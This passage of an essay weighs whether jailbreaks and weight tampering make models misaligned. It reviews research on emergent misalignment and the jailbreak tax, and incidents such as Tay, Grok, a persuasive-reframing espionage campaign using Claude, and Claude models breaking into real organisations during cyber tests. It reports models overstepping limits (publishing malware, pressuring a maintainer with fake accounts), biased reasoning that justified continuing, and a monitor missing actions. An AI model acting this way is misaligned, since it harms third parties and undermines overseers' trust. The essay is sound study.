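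The experiments also provide little evidence about the models that are hardest to jailbreak. Chua and colleagues found the same general arrangement of directions in five families of small models, and HARC also worked on versions of Llama and Qwen with about 70 billion weights. But the method requires access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for leading commercial models.

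With those reservations, the results suggest different answers for different jailbreaks. The strongest case for misalignment is a persona prompt that works while the harm signal stays high. The model then seems to cause harm "knowingly" in Shah and colleagues' broad sense, though someone who thinks a different character is answering could still say the assistant isn't misaligned. A code disguise looks more like a malfunction, because the model's safeguard doesn't detect what it was meant to detect. Persuasive reframing is hard to classify. Llama's results suggest that the user's wording hides the danger from the model, which fits malfunction and misuse, while Qwen's suggest that the model detects the danger and complies anyway.

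### Recognition after weight tampering

An adversary who changes a model's weights can produce either kind of failure. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) altered small versions of Qwen and Llama in three ways. They trained one copy of each model to imitate harmful answers, rewarded another for producing its own, and suppressed the refusal direction in a third. All the altered models complied with nearly every harmful request, scoring close to the maximum of 5 on a scale of harmfulness.

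Kabir and Tiganj then asked the altered models to judge the same requests. The rewarded versions answered about as firmly as the originals that the requests broke safety policy and that a safe assistant should refuse them. The imitating versions had largely lost this ability. Suppressing the refusal direction had almost no effect on Llama's judgements but made Qwen's somewhat worse.

Kabir and Tiganj also added an instruction to reflect on safety before answering. The rewarded version of Qwen fell from 5.0 to 1.0, the bottom of the scale, while the imitating version fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. They attribute this to the rewarded version having kept its sense of harm. Llama fits this explanation less well, because its rewarded version fell from 5.0 to 2.7 and its imitating version from 4.9 to 2.5. If Llama's imitating version had lost its sense of harm, it is puzzling that a reminder about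 safety worked at least as well on it as on the rewarded version.

The rewarded models are the clearest cases in these experiments of models that can recognise a request as harmful and still help. Their judgement appears in their answers, so readers can see it without interpreting an internal signal. If any jailbroken models should be called misaligned with their original developer, these should. But the adversary gave them this disposition, so they are poor evidence that the original models had it.

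Models can also lose their refusals without an adversary. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes how a small model, s1.1-7B, became much more willing to comply with harmful requests after training on mathematical reasoning. While it reasoned about such a request, its signal for harmfulness fell and its signal for compliance rose. The user still asked for something harmful, but nobody had told the model a false story or tried to remove its refusals, so trickery by users can't fully explain why models comply. "Malfunction" describes this case well, since the developer's own harmless training weakened a safeguard.

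### Accepting harmful requests without turning malicious

A person who happily explains to strangers how to make nerve gas would probably be untrustworthy in other ways. If jailbroken models were like that, their answers to innocent questions would show signs of it. Jailbreak researchers seldom check, because their tests consist of harmful requests. yongzx's blog post *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"* contrasts these tests with those in newer research on emergent misalignment, where a typical prompt is "hey I feel bored" and the model fails if its response is dangerous or cruel.

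That research began with the insecure-code models that Marks and colleagues cite in support of their persona account. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes without warning of them. They then asked it eight innocent questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer. The retrained one did so about 20% of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time after similar training. One answer suggested hiring a hitman to a user who said she had had enough of her husband. According to the paper's supplement, GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and scores under 30 counted as misaligned. Researchers call this spread from a narrow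 task to general bad conduct "emergent misalignment".

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with others that they had trained to accept harmful requests. In the second group's training data, 2% of the examples showed the assistant complying with a harmful request and the rest were harmless. These models complied with harmful requests but didn't become broadly malicious. The insecure-code models usually still refused blunt requests for harm, but gave malicious answers to people who had asked for nothing harmful.

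A model that never learned to refuse behaves as if someone had permanently jailbroken it, so it offers a further test. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) tested such a model, a version of GPT-4o at OpenAI whose training left out refusals and rewarded it for answering every query. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time on 44 test questions. These answers came from a few narrow areas, and the model showed no general malice. In one of those areas, though, it suggested suicide to vulnerable users who hadn't asked about it. Wang and colleagues think this probably came from training the model to always be helpful. So a model trained to answer anything may do some harm to ordinary users even if it isn't malicious.

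When Kabir and Tiganj rewarded models for harmful answers in just one category, the models became nearly as compliant in most of the others, with an average of about 4.6 out of 5. The models also claimed to have done things they had no means of doing, and invented facts about things that don't exist. They seem to have learned to go along with whatever the user wanted, even if it was harmful or impossible. That is an exaggerated form of the helpfulness their developers intended, and is quite different from a wish to hurt people.

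Some researchers also use "emergent misalignment" for this wider compliance. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) computed a direction from insecure-code training and added it to the activations of Qwen3.5-27B. The model then gave harmful answers in all 16 categories they tested. But the test requests were harmful, so the result mainly shows that the model had become easier to misuse. It doesn't show how the model would respond to a harmless message, such as someone saying they were bored.

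### Misbehaviour that standard questions miss

Good answers to innocent questions are weaker evidence of alignment than they seem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, both models gave misaligned answers to the standard questions at most about 2% of the time. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the models to answer in a code format that resembled the training examples, the rate rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

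One of the original comparison groups consisted of models trained to write insecure code for users who openly asked for it for teaching purposes. These models had seemed free of broad misalignment, but Dubiński and colleagues found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 after this training when they added cues from the training to the questions. They didn't retest the models trained to accept harmful requests. Those models might also misbehave with innocent users if a conversation resembled their training. Until someone tests this, the evidence that they aren't malicious covers only the standard questions.

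The number of questions is also small. Eight or 44 questions may be enough to reveal a model that praises dictators, but they could easily miss one that gives subtly bad advice.

### The character that jailbreaks and bad training share

The separation between jailbreaks and broad malice is least clear for persona framing. To find out what had changed inside the models that turned malicious, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity down into simpler patterns called features, in this case 2.1 million of them. They looked for features that had become more active after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened the most promising ones to see which controlled the behaviour.

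The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. It was also strongly active on jailbreaks, especially those that ask the model to play a character. Some reasoning models that had earned rewards for bad advice mentioned the DAN jailbreak in their reasoning, although their training hadn't involved it.

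*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Narrow training on bad examples strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web pages for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

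Like the bad training, a persona jailbreak may therefore bring out a nasty character that the model learned from human writing, though only temporarily. If so, a model under a DAN prompt might give harmful answers even to innocent questions, and it would be fair to call the model misaligned while the prompt is having its effect. The evidence is indirect, because a feature that responds to the speech of unpleasant characters would naturally respond to a prompt that describes one, whether or not it causes the model to comply. To test this, researchers would have to weaken the feature during a persona jailbreak and see whether the model starts refusing again.

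A single villainous persona also doesn't fully explain the harmful behaviour. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad example and asked each resulting model whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI system. Models trained on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice always chose the aligned one. Yet the legal and security models were at least as harmful as most of the others, and gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries to over 90% of the questions. A model's description of its own character is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour. Similarly, the rewarded models' ability to judge correctly that requests were harmful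 doesn't show that this judgment affected what they did.

Broad misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become malicious after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, after which its misaligned answers almost disappeared. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. These results are evidence against the idea that the model had acquired a new goal that is hard to remove. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment could survive training on as many as 10,000 examples of good behaviour and reappear when a prompt contained the right cue.

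When weight tampering only teaches a model to accept harmful requests, these results favour the view that the adversary has disabled a safeguard and not given the model wider bad aims. A model that has been taught by tampering to harm unsuspecting users is misaligned under any of the usual definitions that don't require a stable goal. Persuasive reframing and disguised requests are harder to judge from these studies, which mostly changed models' weights or internal activity. One misleading prompt may not affect a model in the same way as training that shapes its behaviour in every conversation. A simple experiment would be to jailbreak a model with a cover story and then ask it something innocent in the same conversation.

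### The jailbreak tax

When a machine breaks, it usually gets worse at its job. If jailbreaks broke models in this sense, a jailbroken model should give worse answers than it would have given had it never learned to refuse. This is hard to measure with bomb recipes, because few people can judge their quality and nobody should test them.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get the answers anyway. The jailbreak tax is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. For example, a model that normally gets 80% of the problems right but only 60% when jailbroken has a tax of 25%. They counted only the cases in which the jailbreak got an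 answer, so refusals didn't count as mistakes.

The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, varied widely between attacks. Attacks that substantially rewrote the prompt reduced a model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced it only slightly. The size of the loss had no clear relation to how often an attack succeeded.

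Nikolić and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, which its developer had already trained to refuse. They reworded school mathematics problems to involve bombs or drugs, which made the model refuse most of them. To control for the odd wording, they made a matching set about unicorns and magic potions. Jailbreaks lowered accuracy by up to 26% compared with the unicorn version. On another pair of questions, for example, a model correctly calculated that one worker would earn 20 kilograms of cargo more than another, but answered 7 when the cargo was changed to contraband and a jailbreak got past the refusal.

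The most informative attacks are the ones that don't reduce accuracy. When researchers had used an instruction to make a model refuse, a second instruction could cancel the first and return accuracy to normal. So getting past a refusal doesn't in itself reduce a model's ability. The loss comes from what some jailbreaks add to the prompt, which the model has to process while it solves the problem.

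### Breakdown or redirection?

Newer models lose less of their ability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on a range of Anthropic's Claude models, using five tests of biology and scientific reasoning. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. The most capable, Opus 4.6, lost 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible before answering.

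How much performance a model lost depended heavily on the type of jailbreak. Role-play and similar attacks reduced performance by less than 10% for every model above Haiku. Ciphers, which disguise the request, reduced it more, apparently because the model has to decode the question before it can answer. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku couldn't, and models that decoded the questions also tended to answer them correctly. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that required a lot of reasoning than on tasks that required only memory, with average losses of 21.8% on the most demanding test and 12.0% on the least.

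The models in this study would answer the test questions without a jailbreak, so the experiment measures how much a jailbreak itself lowers performance, not the effect of overcoming a refusal. In a preliminary result, a version of Opus 4.6 that its developer had trained only to be helpful still lost 40% on a longer task in which it had to act on its own with a jailbreak in place. It presumably had few refusals to overcome, so the jailbreak text must have caused the loss.

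Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from greater ability, since the largest Llama model they tested lost about as much performance when jailbroken as the smallest. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates, while the attacks that reduced performance most in the earlier study had another model rewrite the prompt. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Still, the newer result is the better guide to current models, because it covers many more jailbreaks, including ones that experienced testers had developed against real safeguards.

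Most of this evidence suggests that jailbreaks redirect a model's abilities. A capable model that answers in character, or after reading a cover story, applies nearly all of its normal ability to the attacker's task. That fits misuse, because a tool that works well is more useful to a criminal, and it fits misalignment, because a system with the wrong aim can pursue it competently. It doesn't rule out malfunction, because a model's refusals can fail completely without making it any worse at chemistry. But for these attacks, the small loss of ability does rule out the idea that the model is too confused to understand what it is doing.

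Ciphers are a partial exception. When a weak model makes mistakes decoding a request and gives a poor answer, its failure to refuse may be part of the same confusion. This gives some support to the malfunction verdict for disguised requests, as does the missing harm signal that Chua and colleagues found for code. The support weakens as models improve, because a model that can decode a cipher and reason correctly about the biology in it has understood the request well enough to recognise the danger.

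Tampering with a model's weights to make it help with harm can damage its general ability or leave it mostly intact. Kabir and Tiganj tampered with Llama in three ways, and the resulting versions were about equally willing to help with harm. The original model scored 73.9% on an easy science test. The version trained to imitate harmful answers scored 42.4%, the one trained with rewards for harmful answers scored 69.7%, and the one whose refusal direction they suppressed scored 74.2%.

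## How real incidents were labelled

When an AI system causes trouble in public, the company that built it usually gives the first explanation, often within days and before outsiders have seen much of the evidence. Companies have blamed attackers, a bad software update and a badly configured test. Anthropic revised one explanation within six weeks, after studying its models' actions more closely.

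### Two chatbots on social media

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain young Americans on Twitter and to learn from the people who talked to it. Tay was soon posting racist messages and Holocaust denial. Microsoft suspended the chatbot's account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised and wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay." In the same statement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, he said Microsoft had built filters into the chatbot and stress-tested it. The BBC's *Tay* summed up the apology as blaming nurture, not nature. Madhumita Murgia of The Telegraph called Tay a public relations disaster and suggested that Microsoft would try to pass it off as a well-meaning experiment.

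Lee blames the users but also admits a fault. Users got some of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat their words, while others were Tay's own, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016). Both parts of Lee's explanation fit the dictated tweets. People set out to make Tay say vile things, and a chatbot that publishes whatever a stranger dictates lacks an obvious safeguard, like the oven without a heat shield. The explanation is less complete for the tweets that nobody dictated. If Tay had picked up their content from earlier users, those users had changed how Tay behaved after their conversations ended, which is closer to tampering than to a jailbreaking prompt. Microsoft didn't disclose the exact flaw, so outsiders couldn't check how much of Tay's behaviour the attack explained.

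On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, began praising Hitler and making antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, called the posts irresponsible and dangerous. Grok's developer, xAI, and its owner, Elon Musk, gave three different explanations over the next four days.

On 9 July xAI said it would block hate speech before Grok posted it and update the model "where training could be improved" (CBS News), which suggests a fault in the model. The same day, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate (quoted in Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*, 2025). On 12 July xAI apologised and blamed an update, active for 16 hours, to code "upstream" of the chatbot. It called this cause "independent of the underlying language model"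 (quoted by Wccftech). The update had made Grok susceptible to the posts it was reading, including extremist ones, and had caused it to receive instructions such as not to be afraid of offending politically correct people.

Musk's explanation, that users manipulated Grok and Grok was too compliant, combines misuse with a flaw in the model. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that Grok sometimes brought up the Nazis without prompting, which his explanation doesn't cover. The update explains those posts better. xAI said the update made the system "deviate from its intended behavior", which is close to a definition of malfunction.

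The language model may still have contributed to the posts. The update changed what the model read and what instructions it received, but an instruction to be blunt is not a request to praise Hitler, and another model might have followed it without doing so. PolitiFact reported that a reply from Grok gave a fourth explanation, describing the posts as an error by "an earlier model iteration". That conflicts with xAI's final account.

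### A spying campaign that began with a false story

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets its model Claude write and run software. The company concluded that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

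The operators used persuasive reframing to overcome Claude's training against harmful behaviour. According to Anthropic's full report, they claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. In the shorter account, they told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. They also hid the overall plan from Claude by splitting each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually.

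Anthropic described the espionage campaign as misuse and said that the operators had jailbroken Claude by tricking it. The law firm Paul, Weiss also wrote that the operators had "tricked" Claude. A security analysis by the consultancy Thoughtworks discussed the case in terms of both alignment failure and jailbreaking, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure*. Anthropic's response was consistent with the misuse label. It banned the accounts, notified the authorities and improved its classifiers for detecting malicious activity, but it didn't announce any change to Claude's training.

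The label is based on the facts that there was a culprit and that the culprit lied. The lie was fairly plausible, because security testers do break into computer systems with the owner's consent, and a company's network looks much the same from inside whether or not the company has agreed to a test.

Some of the later tasks are harder to reconcile with the story. Claude created hidden accounts for getting back in, extracted private data and sorted it by its value as intelligence, which a defensive tester would have little reason to do. According to the full report, the operators withheld the wider malicious context, but Claude kept track of its work over sessions lasting several days. It may therefore have seen enough to become suspicious. The report doesn't analyse Claude's reasoning during the attacks, so readers can't tell whether Claude believed the story throughout or noticed problems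 and carried on.

### Break-ins without an attacker

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents and found that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

The models had been working on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them in the prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. Nobody was trying to jailbreak the models, which had received their normal safety training but lacked the classifiers used in Anthropic's products.

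Claude Opus 4.7 failed to solve an exercise involving a fictional company, then found a real company with nearly the same name. It broke in, downloaded user data and deleted an account, even though its reasoning described the company's website as real. An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

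Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a piece of software that didn't exist, and decided to publish a malicious program under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To register, it needed an email address, which seemed to require a phone number, so it looked for money to buy a number before finding a free email service that worked. Fifteen real systems installed the program, and one leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers correctly gave the year as 2026.

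Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) Anthropic argued that the false prompt had led the models, "arguably reasonably", to mistake real systems for simulated ones, that none of the models had pursued a goal of its own, and that the newest had stopped without being asked. It conceded that how far Mythos 5 went was "short of ideal behavior".

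An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor called the episode a malfunction caused by the misconfigured tests. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic's label and argued that a model fails such a test when it attacks a target it should know is real, even if the test environment stops the attack. He quoted Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who thought the July report was not sceptical enough and would have been surprised if Mythos 5 hadn't known "on some level" that the internet was real. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested that the model might have had one tendency to keep attacking and another to write down reassuring reasons. Jeffrey Ladish, another commentator, thought it wasn't obvious what the models had believed.

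On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an incident in its own tests of Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) later attributed the incident partly to failures of alignment, which it defines as whether a model "reliably acts as intended" and respects its limits. Like Millière's definition, this doesn't require the model to have a bad goal.

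By 31 August, Anthropic had attributed the July incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). On 9 September it went further and said plainly that the models' behaviour had been misaligned.

### The evidence behind the new verdict

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) identifies two faults: biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

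Researchers first tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that it was on the real internet. They showed fresh copies of the model the responses it had received from other computers during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be likely signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly concluded this only three times, for about 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation 72% of the time and otherwise ignored the question of whether the system was real.

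Some of that gap is reasonable, because nobody had asked the original model whether each response looked real, and its instructions gave it grounds for thinking realistic details were staged. A better test is whether its actions depended on the belief that the internet was simulated. The researchers restarted the run just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious program, and added signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went on to act outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, with or without those signs.

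That result is hard to reconcile with the July explanation. If the model had continued only because it thought the internet was simulated, doubt about that should have made it stop more often. Whether the internet was real did make some difference, though. When the researchers added a line explicitly stating that the computer was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the program by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

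The researchers also interrupted the run at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had settled on its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the program, it almost never did. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped it in 90% of runs if given immediately before its next move, but in only 40% if the model had taken three turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model's momentum affected how it interpreted new evidence.

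Evidence from inside the model was weaker. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words described those surroundings as real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this result as suggestive at most.

The other two models had different problems. Opus 4.7 already thought its target was real, so extra signs of this made almost no difference. It acted against the company in about 69% of restarted runs, and in about 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. When they added a notice that access was not permitted, the figure fell to 23%, most of it harmless browsing. Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed that it had permission. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had authorised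 it, it always acknowledged that nobody had.

The research model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, turned out to be partly luck. When the researchers restarted it from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when they told it there was no penalty for ending a broken exercise, it always gave up within four turns of losing its original target. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a flaw in the test prevented it. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that this made the company less worried about the case. So the test's design contributed to the harm, as Anthropic had originally argued.

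To find out how much depended on the model, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by breaking the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Such different rates on the same kind of flawed test are good evidence that the flaw doesn't fully explain the harmful actions.

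These percentages probably overstate how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use, because the program running the exercises was set up to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also said that part of the situation was fake, and this time it was right. The re-enactments therefore can't show how often the models would attack someone they accepted was real.

Anthropic found no single cause in Mythos 5's training, but it regrets its choice of which version to release. It had trained two, one of which practised on tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and earned rewards only for accepting failure. The company released the other, partly because employees found it much more usable. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider range of such exercises showed less biased reasoning than the released one, with a median score of 2 rather than 4 on a scale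 where 10 is worst. Because different training can reduce the fault, it belongs at least partly to the model.

### Why the two Anthropic cases got different labels

In both the spying campaign and the tests, someone gave Claude a false account of its situation, and Claude then broke into real organisations' computers. Anthropic calls the spying campaign misuse and the test break-ins misalignment.

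One possible reason is that Mythos 5 was a worse model. The report on the spying campaign doesn't name the operators' model, but the Claude 4 series was current at the time. When Anthropic tested its models for biased reasoning in September 2026, the Claude 4 models it included did worse on average than Mythos 5, so it is hard to argue that the spies' Claude was better at weighing evidence. It may have been less reckless, but the published re-enactments don't include any model that old.

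The false accounts also differed in whether the model could check them. Mythos 5 could have discovered that it had internet access, and it received plenty of evidence that it did, whereas Claude couldn't learn from looking around a company's network that the company had never agreed to a test. The defence that a deceived assistant may still be aligned therefore works better for the spying campaign than for Mythos 5.

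Opus 4.7 is a closer comparison, because it had identified its target as real and proceeded on the assumption that it had permission. Anthropic called this reckless. The spies' Claude had better grounds for that assumption, since people had told it that the work was legitimate, whereas nobody had told Opus 4.7 that the real company was part of the exercise. But a stranger's unverified claim is a poor reason to break into a government agency. Expecting models to reject all such claims would also have drawbacks. Mowshowitz quotes a user who has Claude test his own systems. The user worries that an attacker could give Claude exactly the same reassurances he does, but he doubts that anyone can fix this without making models anxious and suspicious.

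Whether there was someone to blame probably affected the label more than it should have. If a spy had written the prompt saying that there was no internet, and Mythos 5 had behaved as it did in the test, Anthropic could have reported a case of misuse, banned the account and stopped investigating. The spy would have been guilty, but the model would still have dismissed the same evidence and carried on just as recklessly. OpenAI's reliance on the user's misuse in *Raine v. OpenAI* raises a similar problem.

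The label also depended on how closely people read the transcripts. The verdict changed between July and September, although the models and their actions stayed the same and there was still no attacker. Critics and AISI's report may have put pressure on Anthropic, but the company also had new evidence. In July it had published its findings a week after starting its review and had largely trusted the models' written reasoning. One of its automated monitors made a similar mistake, flagging only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning but about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning.

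Researchers could examine the spying campaign in the same way. They could show fresh copies of Claude the tasks it received, separately and then together, and ask whether the tasks looked like a test the target had agreed to. They could also restart the sessions with a notice that the target had not given permission. If Claude then stopped, "misuse" would seem a fairly complete label. The campaign would be a case of misalignment as well if Claude carried on.

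### What companies gain from a label

Calling an incident misuse puts most of the blame on an outsider. Blaming the set-up admits a mistake, but one the company can fix without retraining its model. xAI had a particular reason to say its language model wasn't the cause, because it had launched a new model the day after Grok's antisemitic posts. The companies' explanations may still be true, but these incentives are a reason to ask for evidence.

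Admitting misalignment is usually more damaging, so Anthropic's September verdict is more believable than a change in the opposite direction would have been. Still, the company had its own interests here. It wants governments and AI companies to coordinate on slowing development of the most advanced AI, and it cited the difficulty of catching such failures as one reason. In the same assessment, it judged the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and probably correctable with current training methods, which reassures customers.

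Outsiders can check such claims only if they can see the transcripts. Anthropic promised to release the transcript in which Mythos 5 published the malicious program, and did so with the September assessment. It also gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and staff for an investigation of the test incidents. Anthropic's report on the spying campaign describes in detail what the attackers did but includes no transcript that would let readers judge how Claude responded to their story.

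## How jailbreaks are classified and counted

Companies explain incidents one at a time, but governments and researchers also want totals. They may want to know what share of incidents involve misuse, or whether new models are better aligned than old ones. These totals depend on how jailbreaks are categorized, and the main classification schemes do this differently.

### Sorting by cause or by damage

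The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Malfunctions are when AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy.

The poison-gas recipe fits most naturally under misuse, because somebody set out to make a weapon. Misalignment has no heading of its own. The closest is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. The experts list this as a malfunction, along with ordinary errors such as made-up facts, so under this scheme a rise in malfunctions could mean more loss of control or more ordinary errors. They also say that the headings can overlap, so a jailbreak filed under misuse could also be a malfunction.

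The MIT AI Risk Repository collects over 1,700 risks from 74 earlier classifications and labels each one by its cause. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the labels show whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after release. Each label has an "other" option for unclear cases. The initiative now applies the same labels to past incidents, according to its *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*.

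These labels are hard to apply to the chemistry teacher case. One person might record a human cause and an intentional outcome, because the poisoner wanted the recipe. Another might record an AI cause, because the model wrote the recipe, but would then have to decide whether the AI's outcome was intentional. The initiative defines an intentional outcome as one expected "from pursuing a goal". We would expect a recipe from a model whose goal is to help its user, but not from one whose goal is to avoid harm. So the label depends on the model's goal, which is in dispute.

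The repository also sorts risks by subject, and this case could fit at least four of its 24 subdivisions. They cover security weaknesses that let people manipulate a system, the use of AI to develop weapons, a lack of robustness, and AI that acts against human goals, especially those of "designers or users". In a jailbreak, the designers and the user want opposite things, so whatever the model does will go against the goals of one or the other.

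The AI Incident Database avoids some of this by attaching several classifications to each incident. One covers the harm and its sector, another covers the system's goal, technology and technical failure, and a third uses MIT's labels. A jailbreak can therefore have a human cause under one classification and a technical failure under another.

The European Union's AI Act defines serious incidents mainly by the damage they cause. An incident or malfunction of an AI system counts if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a model writes out the poison-gas recipe and nobody uses it, there is probably no serious incident, however badly the safeguards failed. If the poisoner kills someone with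 the gas, that may well count as one, even if everyone blames the poisoner.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many terms in this definition vague or undefined. For instance, it is unclear how much the recipe must have contributed to the death for the model to have "indirectly" led to it. The European Commission drafted guidance in 2025 to clarify the definition.

The Act's reporting rule for high-risk systems usually won't apply to a general chatbot, but developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The EU postponed many of its high-risk rules in 2026 but did not postpone the reporting duties for general-purpose models, according to National Law Review. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under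 the EU AI Act*. That should make it easier for a company to report a death before anyone has decided whether to blame the model.

### When researchers count compliance as misalignment

Alignment researchers often count it as an alignment failure when a model helps a criminal, even though the criminal asked for the help. The open-source tool Petri, for example, classifies compliance this way. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has now handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds tests for AI.

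A Petri audit involves three models. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, and an auditor model acts it out, playing the user and inventing any documents and tools the scenario needs. The auditor talks with the target model, the one under test, for up to 30 turns by default. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores the target from 1 to 10 on a list of dimensions, citing the messages that support each score. The current version has over 170 scenarios and 38 dimensions, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

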